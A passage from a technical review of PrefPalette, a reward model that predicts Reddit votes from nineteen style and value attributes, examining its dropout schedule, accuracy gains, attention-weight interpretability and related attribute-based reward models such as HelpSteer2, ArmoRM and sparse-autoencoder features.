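Running nineteen predictors alongside the preference model is expensive, since every reply has to pass through about twenty models instead of one. Li and colleagues therefore train PrefPalette to manage without them. At random points in training, they leave out the attributes, so that h_combined is simply h. The probability of leaving them out at step t of T is

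p(t) = min(0.8, t / 0.75T).

Training lasts 100,000 steps. The probability rises from 20% at step 15,000 to 40% at step 30,000 and reaches its maximum of 80% at step 60,000. It averages 56% over the whole run.

Early in training, the model nearly always receives the attributes along with the text. Later it usually predicts votes from the text alone, which should lead it to represent the useful attribute patterns in h. Li and colleagues call this internalising the attributes. But the loss does not directly require it, because no term compares h with h_attr. The model could also reduce its loss by learning other patterns in the text, as a direct model does.

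*Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015) proposes an older method that gives the final model a more explicit target than PrefPalette does. The method uses information available only during training, such as a doctor's written report on a biopsy image. It trains one classifier on the reports, then trains a second on the images to match both the first one's probabilities and the true diagnoses. PrefPalette has no such intermediate target, so its text model has to learn from the votes alone what the attributes contributed.

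Removing inputs at random has worked in other fields. *Input Dropout for Spatially Aligned Modalities* (2020) trained image models with an additional input, such as depth or a thermal image, and randomly withheld it. The models then did better on ordinary images alone in every application tested, including object detection and haze removal. Unlike a thermal image, however, PrefPalette's attributes add no new information, so any benefit has to come from what the predictors learned from Llama's rewrites.

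The best schedule depends on how people will use the model. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) describes a robot that normally has all its inputs but sometimes loses its camera. During training, the removal probability rises and then returns to zero, so training ends under normal conditions. *MSNN-LINet* (2026), a network that combines several input streams, caps the probability at 48%. PrefPalette's higher cap of 80% makes sense for a model that will usually run without its predictors, and the remaining 20% lets the attention mechanism keep training until the end.

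Running without the predictors makes the model harder to interpret, because it has no attributes to assign attention weights to. Anyone who wants to know which attributes the model attended to has to run all nineteen predictors, and the prediction may then differ from the faster version's. Li and colleagues do not say which version they used to measure accuracy.

### Where PrefPalette departs from a direct reward model

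The two designs share their beginning and end, and differ in what happens between reading the text and computing the score.

| Step | Direct reward model | PrefPalette |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None | Train nineteen attribute predictors on rewrites |
| Read the post and reply | Compute h | Compute h |
| Measure attributes | None | Compute h₁ to h₁₉ from the reply |
| Combine | None | Weight the attributes by attention and add γh_attr to h |
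| Score the reply | wᵀh + b | wᵀ(h + γh_attr) + b |
| Learn from votes | Bradley–Terry loss | Same loss, with the attributes left out at random |

If γ is zero or the attributes are absent, PrefPalette's score is the same as a direct model's, so PrefPalette is an attribute-assisted model. The text's hidden state, h, feeds directly into the score through what Debot and Marra call a sidechannel, which is the only channel for most of the later training.

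Deleting h from the final sum would not make PrefPalette an attribute-only model either, because the attention weights would still depend on h and the attributes' hidden states contain more than attribute values. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses the term leakage for when a model's concept values carry information other than the concepts they are named after. A hidden state of 3,200 numbers can carry much more of this extra information than a single score can. For example, the humour predictor processes the whole reply, so its hidden state may also reflect the reply's topic or length, which the preference model can then use as part of the humour attribute.

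## What PrefPalette's accuracy tests and attribute weights show

Li and colleagues tested PrefPalette on 45 subreddits by having it predict which of two comments received more net votes. They compared it with GPT-4o, which answered from a prompt, and with several models trained on votes. The simplest of these is a direct model built on a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. A second version also receives the posting time. Li and colleagues call it the "ValueScope" baseline because ValueScope's vote predictor used posting times too. PrefPalette-Score adds the nineteen attribute scores to the model's input text, whereas the full PrefPalette uses the attribute predictors' hidden states.

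| Model | Accuracy on comments from 2022 | Accuracy on comments from January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 57.9% | – |
| Direct model | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| Direct model with time of posting | 83.7% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette-Score | 84.0% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% | 69.3% |

Both versions of PrefPalette also seem to receive the time of posting. Li and colleagues credit posting times for how well the last three models' accuracy held up in January, and PrefPalette without its attributes scores 83.7%, the same as the baseline with posting times.

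### Where the 46.6% gain comes from

The paper's main claim is that PrefPalette outperforms GPT-4o by 46.6%. This is a relative gain. PrefPalette's accuracy is 84.9% and GPT-4o's is 57.9%, a difference of 27.0 percentage points. Training on votes accounts for 23.0 of those points, since the direct model reaches 80.9%, a relative gain of 39.7% over GPT-4o. The time of posting adds 2.8 points and the attributes add 1.2.

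GPT-4o is also a weak baseline because it had no access to the communities' votes. It scored 57.8% when asked to reason step by step, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 56.3%.

The 1.2-point gain means 12 more correct answers per 1,000 pairs, or about 7% of the baseline's errors. Li and colleagues trained each model three times from different random starting points, and the averages varied by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the gain. PrefPalette-Score, which uses the predictors' scores alone, beats the baseline by 0.3 points, a difference within that variation. Most of the gain therefore appears only when the model receives the predictors' hidden states.

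PrefPalette has an attention mechanism that PrefPalette-Score lacks, and it also receives hidden states instead of scores. Either difference could contribute to the improvement, which Li and colleagues attribute to weighting the attributes according to context. A language model may also make poor use of numbers written into its text, in which case PrefPalette-Score's results understate how useful the scores are.

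PrefPalette is also larger than the baseline, because it runs nineteen extra networks of 1 billion parameters each when its attributes are switched on. A suitable control would give the preference model nineteen predictors of the same size that carry no information about the attributes, for example because they were trained on pairs with shuffled attribute levels. If these also raised accuracy by a point, the attributes would not explain the gain. Li and colleagues report neither this control nor a comparison with a single direct model of similar total size.

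### Differences between communities

Li and colleagues report that the gains are most pronounced in communities with well-established norms, such as r/AskHistorians (91.6% accuracy) and r/confession (91.8%). The direct model already reached 89.0% and 89.9% there. Compared with the baseline that knows the time of posting, PrefPalette gained 1.1 points in r/AskHistorians and 1.4 in r/confession, less than the 1.7 points it gained in r/ProgrammerHumor, where its accuracy was only 75.7%. PrefPalette removed 12% of that baseline's errors in r/AskHistorians, 15% in r/confession and 7% in r/ProgrammerHumor, so the claim is better supported if gains are measured by the share of errors removed.

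High accuracy can also have little to do with style or values. In r/AskOuija, people spell out answers to a question by posting one letter each. The direct model was right 89.0% of the time, and PrefPalette's attributes raised the baseline's accuracy from 90.3% to 90.6%. A single letter shows little formality or benevolence, so the models must be using other cues to predict which comments get votes.

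Li and colleagues also trained versions with only the nine attributes of style and manner, or only the ten Schwartz values. The last three columns of the table give each version's gain, in percentage points, over the model without attributes.

| Community | Accuracy without attributes | Gain from style and manner | Gain from Schwartz values | Gain from all nineteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/humor | 87.3% | +4.5 | +1.3 | +4.1 |
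| r/destiny2 | 71.2% | +2.1 | +2.3 | +1.7 |
| r/unpopularopinion | 69.0% | +1.2 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| r/TooAfraidToAsk | 70.8% | +0.9 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| r/Conservative | 74.5% | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| r/KitchenConfidential | 77.4% | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Average of 45 | 83.7% | +0.8 | +0.7 | +1.2 |

Average accuracy is 84.5% with the style and manner attributes alone, 84.4% with the values alone and 84.9% with all nineteen attributes. The two lists could contain overlapping information. Almost any set of extra predictors might also help this much, since two lists with such different contents help about equally. In r/Conservative, each list adds 0.9 points and combining them adds nothing further.

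The result in r/humor is the best evidence that the content of the attributes matters. Adding nine predictors of style and manner raised accuracy there from 87.3% to 91.8%, removing about a third of the errors, while adding ten predictors of values raised it by only 1.3 points. The number of extra networks can't explain the difference, since the larger set helped less. Judgments in a forum about jokes plausibly depend more on humour and sarcasm than on security or tradition.

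In r/humor, r/destiny2 (a video-game forum) and r/KitchenConfidential, using all nineteen attributes was less accurate than using one of the shorter lists, by 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1 points. These differences may be noise. Li and colleagues set aside 3% of the posts for testing, and they give two dataset sizes, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs. If 3% of a community's pairs are test pairs, an accuracy of 87.3% has a standard error of 1.9 points at the smaller size (300 test pairs) and 0.6 points at the larger (3,000). The differences between models are somewhat more certain than this because all the models are tested on the same pairs, but a few tenths of a point in one forum is still weak evidence. The gain in r/humor is large enough to take seriously with either standard error.

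### Comments from the following month

The training data end in December 2022. On comments from January 2023, accuracy fell by 15.6 points for PrefPalette and 15.7 for the baseline with posting times. PrefPalette kept its small lead, but the attributes did not noticeably slow the decline. The direct model without posting times fell by 24.7 points, to 56.2%.

Li and colleagues suggest in their results that information about time made the models more robust, which fits the table. In their conclusion they write that conditioning on the nineteen attributes improves robustness, but the evidence for that is a difference of 0.1 points.

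Communities are unlikely to have changed their tastes enough in a month to explain the drop. The models may have learned the topics, news and running jokes of 2022, or the January pairs may differ from the earlier ones in some other way. Li and colleagues did not test GPT-4o on the January comments. If GPT-4o were as accurate on those as on the 2022 comments, PrefPalette's advantage over it, which is the main result, would shrink from 27 points to about 11.

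### The weight profiles

PrefPalette's other promised benefit is interpretability. Li and colleagues average each attribute's attention weight over a community's comments:

I_i = average of α_i(x, y) over all posts x and replies y in the community.

They treat this average as the importance of attribute i to the community. The table gives their examples.

| Community | Highest weights | Lowest weights |
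|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | Verbosity, stimulation | Security, power |
| r/MaliciousCompliance | Sarcasm, directness | Assertiveness, power |
| r/RoastMe | Directness, sarcasm | Achievement, security |
| r/2meirl4meirl | Tradition, humour | Formality, assertiveness |
| r/femalefashionadvice | Hedonism, tradition | Sarcasm, power |
| r/dataisbeautiful | Stimulation, empathy | Security, achievement |

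Several of these profiles are what a visitor to the forums would expect. Users of r/AskHistorians want long answers, and people go to r/RoastMe to have strangers insult their photographs. Supportiveness has its highest weight in r/raisedbynarcissists, a support forum. Li and colleagues link these cases to earlier research on online communities and regard them as support for their model.

Other entries are harder to explain. Tradition has the highest weight in r/2meirl4meirl, where people share bleak jokes about their own lives, and empathy ranks second in a forum for charts. Achievement has its highest weight in r/nottheonion, which collects real news stories that read like satire. A reader could invent a reason for each of these, which makes it hard to judge the profiles by how sensible they look.

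Li and colleagues also list the leading attributes beside individual predictions. In r/humor, they list stimulation (7.80), empathy (7.67) and humour (7.48) beside both a pair that PrefPalette got right and one that it got wrong. The numbers are also identical for right and wrong predictions in each of the other two forums they illustrate, so they seem to describe the forum and can't explain why the model chose one comment over another. Yet Li and colleagues attribute a correct prediction in r/confession to an emphasis on empathy and supportiveness, although the attributes listed beside it are stimulation, directness and hedonism.

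Stimulation has the highest weight in all three forums. Li and colleagues suggest that the model has learned that intellectually engaging content does well everywhere, but Schwartz defines stimulation as novelty and excitement. The attribute might also rank first because its predictor's hidden state is useful for reasons unrelated to stimulation.

### Checking the weights against human ratings

To test the weights, Li and colleagues chose the two attributes with the highest weights in r/AskHistorians and the two with the lowest. Four trained annotators compared the comments in 100 pairs for stimulation, security and power on a five-point scale. Li and colleagues measured verbosity by character count, then correlated each attribute with the comments' vote scores.

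| Attribute in r/AskHistorians | Weight | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | High | 0.12 |
| Stimulation | High | 0.10 |
| Security | Low | −0.04 |
| Power | Low | −0.06 |

Verbosity also had a correlation of −0.06 in r/HighQualityGifs, where its weight is low. Li and colleagues say that the pattern confirms the weights and that the correlations are modest because many factors affect a preference.

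With 100 pairs, though, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√99, or 0.10. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.29 for stimulation and from −0.25 to 0.14 for power, so the two overlap for most of their length. If the samples were independent and both attributes had the same true correlation, their measured correlations would differ by at least 0.16 about a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues would have needed nearly 800 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.10.

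Under the test, high-weight attributes should also have positive correlations, although an attention weight has no sign. If r/AskHistorians strongly disliked appeals to power, power would matter a great deal there but its correlation would be well below zero. It is fairer to compare the sizes of the correlations, which are 0.12 and 0.10 against 0.04 and 0.06. Their average size is 0.08, the same as would be expected from four attributes unrelated to the votes, each measured on 100 pairs.

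The check is too small to refute the weights either. Li and colleagues write that human annotations have not directly validated the attribute dimensions, and they warn practitioners against treating the learned attributes as objective truths.

### What an attention weight leaves out

A high weight on sarcasm in r/MaliciousCompliance doesn't show whether sarcasm helps or harms a comment there, because the direction depends on s, not on the weight. An attribute's weight can also fall just because another attribute's weight rose. The weights divide only the attribute part of the score, so they would look the same even if that part were tiny and the text alone decided nearly every comparison, as it must when PrefPalette runs without its predictors.

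Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the same kind of attention that PrefPalette uses, in models that classify texts or answer questions. It compared each word's attention weight with other measures of the word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is changed slightly. In recurrent networks, which read a text in order and so mix information from other words into each word's hidden state, the average rank correlation between attention weights and these measures was only 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset.

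Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would give the same output. In one negative film review, the model's attention fell mainly on "waste", but moving it to "was" left the prediction unchanged. They conclude that displaying attention weights can mislead people about why a model made a decision. They also caution that the other importance measures aren't the ground truth and that a prediction may have several valid explanations.

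One of their results is more encouraging for PrefPalette. In simpler networks, which process each word separately, the correlations were 0.48 to 0.84. PrefPalette's nineteen predictors are also separate networks, so information from the state labelled formality does not enter the state labelled humour. But all nineteen process the same reply and may represent much of the same information about it.

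In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a more direct test. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision, even though these models typically divided their attention among ten or fewer sentences. They call attention a noisy guide to importance.

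A researcher could run the same test on PrefPalette by setting the weight of verbosity to zero in r/AskHistorians, rescaling the other eighteen weights, and counting how many predictions change, then doing the same for security. If removing verbosity changed no more predictions than removing security, verbosity's place at the top of the profile would be little evidence of its importance to the predictions.

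### The case for the weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) gave the best-known defence in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They object that Jain and Wallace changed the weights by hand for one text at a time, whereas a model learns its weights together with its other parameters. Finding another set of weights that fits a prediction does not make the learned set meaningless. Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which describes what the model did.

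To test whether learned weights contain real information, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler model that processed each word separately. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital records, the simpler model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.75 with the learned weights and 0.40 with equal weights. It was 0.50 with weights from a model trained to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. The learned weights evidently contained information about which words were useful. In one of the four datasets, though, the imitator's weights worked just as well, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that such imitators should give pause to anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

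Wiegreffe and Pinter recommend first checking whether a model performs worse without its learned attention weights. Replacing them with equal weights lowered the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.71 on the diabetes task but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. For PrefPalette, the check would fix every weight at 1/19. If accuracy stayed near 84.9%, the model would not need the learned weights that the profiles describe. Wiegreffe and Pinter also compare the weights of models trained from different random starting points. Li and colleagues trained PrefPalette three times but report only how much its accuracy varied, so it is unknown whether tradition would have the largest weight in r/2meirl4meirl every time.

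Later work gives qualified support to both sides. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are incorrect. But they defend a processed version of the weights that isolates the components affecting the output, whereas PrefPalette's profiles average the raw weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) studies the question that matters for PrefPalette, how well the weights identify informative hidden states. It finds that they can serve as a proxy, but not when the attention scores are close together. This is a reason to be wary of rankings like r/humor's, in which the top three attributes have weights of 7.80, 7.67 and 7.48. If these figures are percentages, an equal split would give every attribute 5.3.

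PrefPalette's attribute weights are arguably steadier when averaged over many comments than for single texts, and meaningless weights would be unlikely to put verbosity first in r/AskHistorians and sarcasm first in r/MaliciousCompliance. The averaged weights are therefore a useful source of hypotheses about a community, but testing those hypotheses still requires votes or interventions on the model.

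### From weights to contributions

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models use words they have been told to avoid, describes attention weights as a routing signal and not a direct indicator of how a model uses information. PrefPalette's equations illustrate the difference. If humour has a weight of 0.30 for both replies in a pair and s is 1 for both, humour adds the same amount to each score and doesn't affect which reply wins. If sarcasm has a weight of only 0.05 but s is 3 for one reply and −3 for the other, it separates their scores by 0.05 × 6 = 0.30, or 0.15 after multiplying by a γ of 0.5. If the replies are otherwise evenly matched, this gives the first a 54% chance of winning.

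Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, tested a measure based on this difference. Their reward model contains 20 small scorers, called experts, and a router that uses the prompt to decide how much weight each expert gets. The final score is the weighted sum of the experts' scores, much like the attribute part of PrefPalette's. For each expert k, they define the contribution to a comparison as

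c_k = π_k(x) · [r_k(x, chosen) − r_k(x, rejected)],

where π_k is the expert's weight and r_k its score.

People usually interpret an expert by reading the examples where it matters most. Using a single model trained on Reddit comparisons, Wang and colleagues selected such examples in three ways and checked how well the examples represented the expert's role in the model's decisions.

| Examples selected by | Expert and full model prefer the same reply | Expert prefers the reply that people chose | Removing the expert changes the decision |
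|---|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.9% | 64.2% | 8.3% |
| Difference in the expert's scores | 85.6% | 64.9% | 7.5% |
| Contribution | 93.4% | 78.9% | 7.9% |

Contributions did best on the first two measures, but routing weights did slightly better on the third, which is the only one that intervenes on the model. The agreement measure also favours contributions by construction, because an expert with a large contribution towards one reply will often make the total favour that reply too. When Wang and colleagues trained a model without the terms that encourage experts to specialise, agreement was 99.8%, yet removing an expert changed only 0.02% of decisions. The model in the table was trained to have distinctive contributions. Wang and colleagues describe their measures as indirect proxies that cannot prove that an interpretation is unique or complete.

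Contributions can also be a poor guide to causal effects. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) split the scores of two reward models exactly into the contributions of 64 internal components, then replaced each component's activity on the preferred text with its activity on the rejected text and measured the effect. The average rank correlation between contribution and causal effect was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one comparison, the last layers contributed most to the score, but the first layer had the largest effect because everything after it depended on its output. Nadaf cautions that the test used only one pair of texts for each of three qualities.

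This problem affects PrefPalette's attributes less because they enter at the last step. With the other weights held fixed, deleting attribute i changes a reply's score by exactly γα_i s_i, and no later layer can offset the change. Li and colleagues could use the models they have already trained to calculate each attribute's signed contribution to every comparison, then average those contributions by community. The averages would show whether sarcasm raises or lowers scores in r/MaliciousCompliance, and by how much compared with the text alone.

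Such a calculation would still depend on each predictor measuring the attribute it is named after, and the predictors' 98% to 100% accuracy was measured only on Llama's rewrites. Comparing their scores for all nineteen attributes, such as "stimulation", with human ratings of ordinary comments would show whether the names fit what the predictors measure in those comments too.

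## Attributes fitted to or extracted from ratings of AI responses

PrefPalette's developers chose its nineteen attributes before training it on any votes. Researchers who build reward models for chatbots have both chosen attributes in advance and extracted them from preference data. Most of their data are judgments of AI responses, but one study also measures how well a short list of extracted attributes predicts votes on Reddit.

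### Rating responses on a fixed list

The most direct way to get attribute values is to ask people for them. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 American annotators rated chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The dataset has two responses to each of 10,681 prompts, and at least three people rated each response.

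In the final ratings, annotators agree well on helpfulness and correctness (weighted κ of 0.79 for each) and less well on verbosity (0.55), coherence (0.43) and complexity (0.43). Agreement is this high partly because quality control removed about half of all annotations, including every prompt where annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Some of those differences may have reflected taste, and data used to model communities would need to keep them.

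Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the five ratings. To train chatbots with it, they combined three of the ratings into one score:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

They chose the weights that best separated good from bad responses in RewardBench, a test in which a reward model picks the better of two responses. The weights are the same for every prompt. The relative sizes of the helpfulness and correctness weights mean little, because the two attributes are almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.94.

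### Weights that depend on the prompt

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model that lets the weights vary. ArmoRM first learns to predict 19 ratings from eight datasets, including helpfulness, honesty, safety and the readability of code. Some ratings are near-duplicates. For example, ArmoRM has separate helpfulness ratings learned from human annotators and from GPT-4, because the two followed different instructions.

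Most of the 19 ratings rise with length, so the next step corrects for verbosity:

r′_i = r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues set each λ_i so that the corrected rating is uncorrelated with verbosity in a reference dataset. This stops the model from rewarding padding, but it also removes credit for any real benefit that comes with length.

Finally, a small network reads the prompt x and produces 19 weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The score of a response y is the weighted sum

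R(x, y) = g₁(x) · r′₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) · r′₁₉(x, y).

This network learns from pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry loss, while the rest of the model stays fixed. Suppose a cautious response is rated 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness, and a frank one is rated 0.2 and 0.8. A question about explosives might call for weights of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on helpfulness, so the cautious response scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.32. A question about algebra might call for weights of 0.1 and 0.9, so the frank one scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.36.

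PrefPalette computes its attention weights in a similar way, but these weights can differ between two replies to the same post. ArmoRM gives two responses to the same prompt the same weights, and a response can affect the score only through its ratings. This makes ArmoRM much closer than PrefPalette to an attribute-only model.

In June 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size and 89.3 for a HelpSteer2 model about 40 times larger. The attributes may not account for all of the gain, since ArmoRM was also trained on several hundred thousand ratings.

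Researchers have since reused both sets of attributes. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains language models on mixtures of ArmoRM's ratings and tests them on ratings left out of training. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses HelpSteer2's five attributes to define target profiles and tests how well a model can steer towards each. Nadaf compared ArmoRM's internals with those of a reward model that has a single output. In the single-output model, the preference for one text over another reached half its final strength about 90% of the way through the network, whichever quality the texts differed in. In ArmoRM, this point came earlier on average and varied much more between pairs of texts. Nadaf attributes the difference to ArmoRM's several objectives and prompt-dependent weights.

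### Directions that need not have names

A fixed list can reveal only the preferences its designers thought of. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *PAL* that human preferences are more complex than axes chosen by designers. Their PAL model learns a few unnamed prototypes from everyone's data and describes each person as a mixture of them. After ten comparisons from each new user, it predicted 91.6% of their other choices between summaries of Reddit posts. This was an easy case because the dataset's users differed only in whether they preferred longer or shorter summaries.

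Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, extract a much larger set of directions for their Decomposed Reward Models. A language model represents a prompt x and response y as a list of numbers, φ(x, y). For each comparison, they calculate the difference

z = φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected).

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which these differences vary most. It then adds directions in order of remaining variation, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, until it has as many directions as the list has numbers (2,048 for the smallest model). Each direction w works as a reward model with the score wᵀφ(x, y), and any other linear scorer is a weighted sum of these directions.

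PCA finds the directions along which responses vary most, and these need not match attributes that people have words for. Suppose responses vary in formality and politeness, each with a variance of 1, and the two attributes have a correlation of 0.6. The first direction is then formality plus politeness, which accounts for 80% of the variation. The second is formality minus politeness, which is high for a formal but rude response and has no everyday name. PCA has to mix the two attributes because they are correlated and its directions must be uncorrelated.

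The directions also describe how the responses differ and depend very little on which ones people preferred. PCA uses the products zzᵀ, which stay the same when swapping the winner and the loser turns z into −z. The judgments therefore affect the directions only through the average difference, which PCA normally subtracts first. The method accounts for a user's taste afterwards by testing each direction on a few of that user's comparisons and giving more weight to directions with a lower Bradley–Terry loss.

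Luo and colleagues report that one direction predicted preferences about humour with 96.4% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for a single reward model. They chose it by trying 100 directions on the test questions, which inflates the result. With about 80 questions, the best of 100 random guessers would score about 64% on average, so luck can explain only part of the 96.4%.

A fairer test used five examples to adapt the weights to each of five qualities, such as humour and scientific rigour. Average accuracy was 90.0% with the PCA directions, 84.8% with 100 random directions weighted in the same way, and 71.4% with the single model, so most of the gain came from adapting to examples rather than from PCA. With a larger language model, PCA had a similar advantage over the better set of random directions (93.1% to 87.5%), and the single model scored 84.4%.

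Luo and colleagues did not examine what each direction represents. They warn that their method does not control what the directions mean, so some could capture harmful preferences without anyone noticing.

A language model can name the attributes from the start. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o suggest why people preferred the winning response in 18,319 chatbot comparisons. Of the 4,469 distinct reasons it produced, more than 89% fall into 21 categories, led by clarity, thoroughness and accuracy. This percentage is a share of GPT-4o's suggestions and does not measure how well the categories predict anyone's choices, although the paper describes it as 89% of the variation in preferences between individuals.

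### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extract the attributes first, name them afterwards, and then test how well they predict preferences. They begin with text embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's:

e = embedding(A) − embedding(B).

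An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. One part, the encoder, converts the input into a code, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the input from the code. In a sparse autoencoder, most of the numbers in the code must be zero for any given input. Leaving out constant terms, the version that Movva and colleagues use is

z = keep the largest values of (W₁e), and ê = W₂z.

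Training adjusts the tables W₁ and W₂ to make the rebuilt difference, ê, as close as possible to e. The code z has 32 numbers, called features, of which about four are active (not zero) in an average pair. Each column of W₂ holds the embedding pattern that one feature stands for.

Suppose response A is a joke full of slang and response B is a numbered guide. The code might be +2 for joking, +1 for slang, −1.5 for step-by-step advice and zero for the other 29 features. A positive number means A has more of the feature, and a negative number means B does. The decoder then adds twice the joking pattern to the slang pattern and subtracts 1.5 times the advice pattern.

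Sparsity makes the features easier to name. Because the network uses only about four features for each pair, it does best if each feature captures a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one response joking and the other not. In PCA, every direction can contribute a little to every pair, and the directions must be at right angles to each other. When Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with PCA on the same embeddings, an average of 4.9 of 32 directions received reliable names, compared with 19.6 of 32 autoencoder features.

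The number of features depends partly on what researchers choose. In one dataset, an autoencoder with 32 features yielded 24 distinct, reliably named differences between responses, while one with 128 yielded 72. The extra features did not improve the prediction of preferences, but they show that neither 32 nor Vodrahalli and colleagues' 21 is the number of preferences people have.

Other researchers build autoencoders into the reward model itself. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) has GPT-4o name the features and then sorts them by whether they go with or against human preferences. *SparseRM* (2025) predicts preferences from a few selected features. On a test of truthfulness, four of its ten most prominent features concerned whether a statement was correct.

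### Naming the features and testing them on preferences

To name a feature, Movva and colleagues show GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the responses. They repeat this with different pairs to get five candidate names. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then reads 300 other pairs and judges which response fits each name better. They keep the name for which these judgments correlate best with the feature's values, provided the correlation is statistically significant.

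A name that passes this test can still describe its feature imprecisely. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average was 0.33. On Reddit, responses with a feature named for long, detailed explanations or personal anecdotes won 29 percentage points more often, while those with a feature named for detailed, multi-sentence explanations won 10 points less often. The names are nearly the same, so at least one must be an inaccurate description of its feature. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the names as a starting point and reading examples.

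The last step relates each feature to people's choices by logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ).

Here ℓ is the difference in word count and β_j is the effect of feature j. Without ℓ, the estimated effect of any feature that is common in long responses would include the effect of a preference for length.

Movva and colleagues measured how much the features capture together by predicting choices from all of them. They compared the result with a regression on the full embeddings and with a direct reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the AUC for five datasets, excluding questions that have an objectively correct answer.

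| Dataset | Sparse features | Full embeddings | Direct reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment, value-related conversations | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM, conversations on contentious topics | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit, from the Stanford Human Preferences data | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
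| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

On average, the features achieve about two thirds of the direct model's improvement over guessing, which is fairly good for an attribute-only model with about four active features per pair. The share is 93% on LMArena, 65% on Reddit and only 30% on HH-RLHF. Much of the loss on HH-RLHF occurs before the autoencoder, because the response embeddings leave out information that the direct model can use, including how well a response fits its prompt.

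Community Alignment also contains annotators' own explanations of their choices, which the method does not use. For 5,000 comparisons, a language model judged whether an explanation mentioned any of the pair's four active features. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. Stated reasons are an imperfect standard. The judge was also told to ignore direction, so an explanation that praised a response for discussing AI would match a feature for avoiding the subject. The result shows that the features often concern what annotators had in mind, but it does not show that the regression gives them the right sign.

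### Preferences that the data cannot measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference for an attribute is measurable if the two responses in a pair sometimes differ on it, and expressed if that difference helps predict which response people choose. The autoencoder finds the measurable preferences without using people's choices, and the regression finds which of them are expressed.

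If the responses never differ on attribute j, z_j is zero in every pair, and so is β_j z_j, whatever the value of β_j. The data therefore fit a strong liking, a strong dislike and indifference equally well. The problem is milder when differences are rare. If only 1% of 10,000 pairs differ in humour, the estimate of how often the funnier response wins is based on 100 pairs and has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

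Coherence ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness in HelpSteer, whose responses came from a weaker model, and 0.50 in its successor, HelpSteer2. Nearly all the HelpSteer2 responses are coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4. People probably value coherence as much as before, but the newer responses offer fewer chances to observe that preference.

The way researchers generate responses limits which attributes they can learn from the ratings. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment had one model write four responses that reflected diverse values, and these responses differ more in content, such as whether they mention social justice or recommend luxury products.

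The members and moderators of a subreddit determine how its comments differ, so if moderators delete most jokes, votes are weak evidence of whether members enjoy them. The same problem could affect PrefPalette's profiles, where low weights on power and security in several subreddits may mean that members don't care about these values, or only that comments there seldom differ in them.

### The same attribute in different datasets

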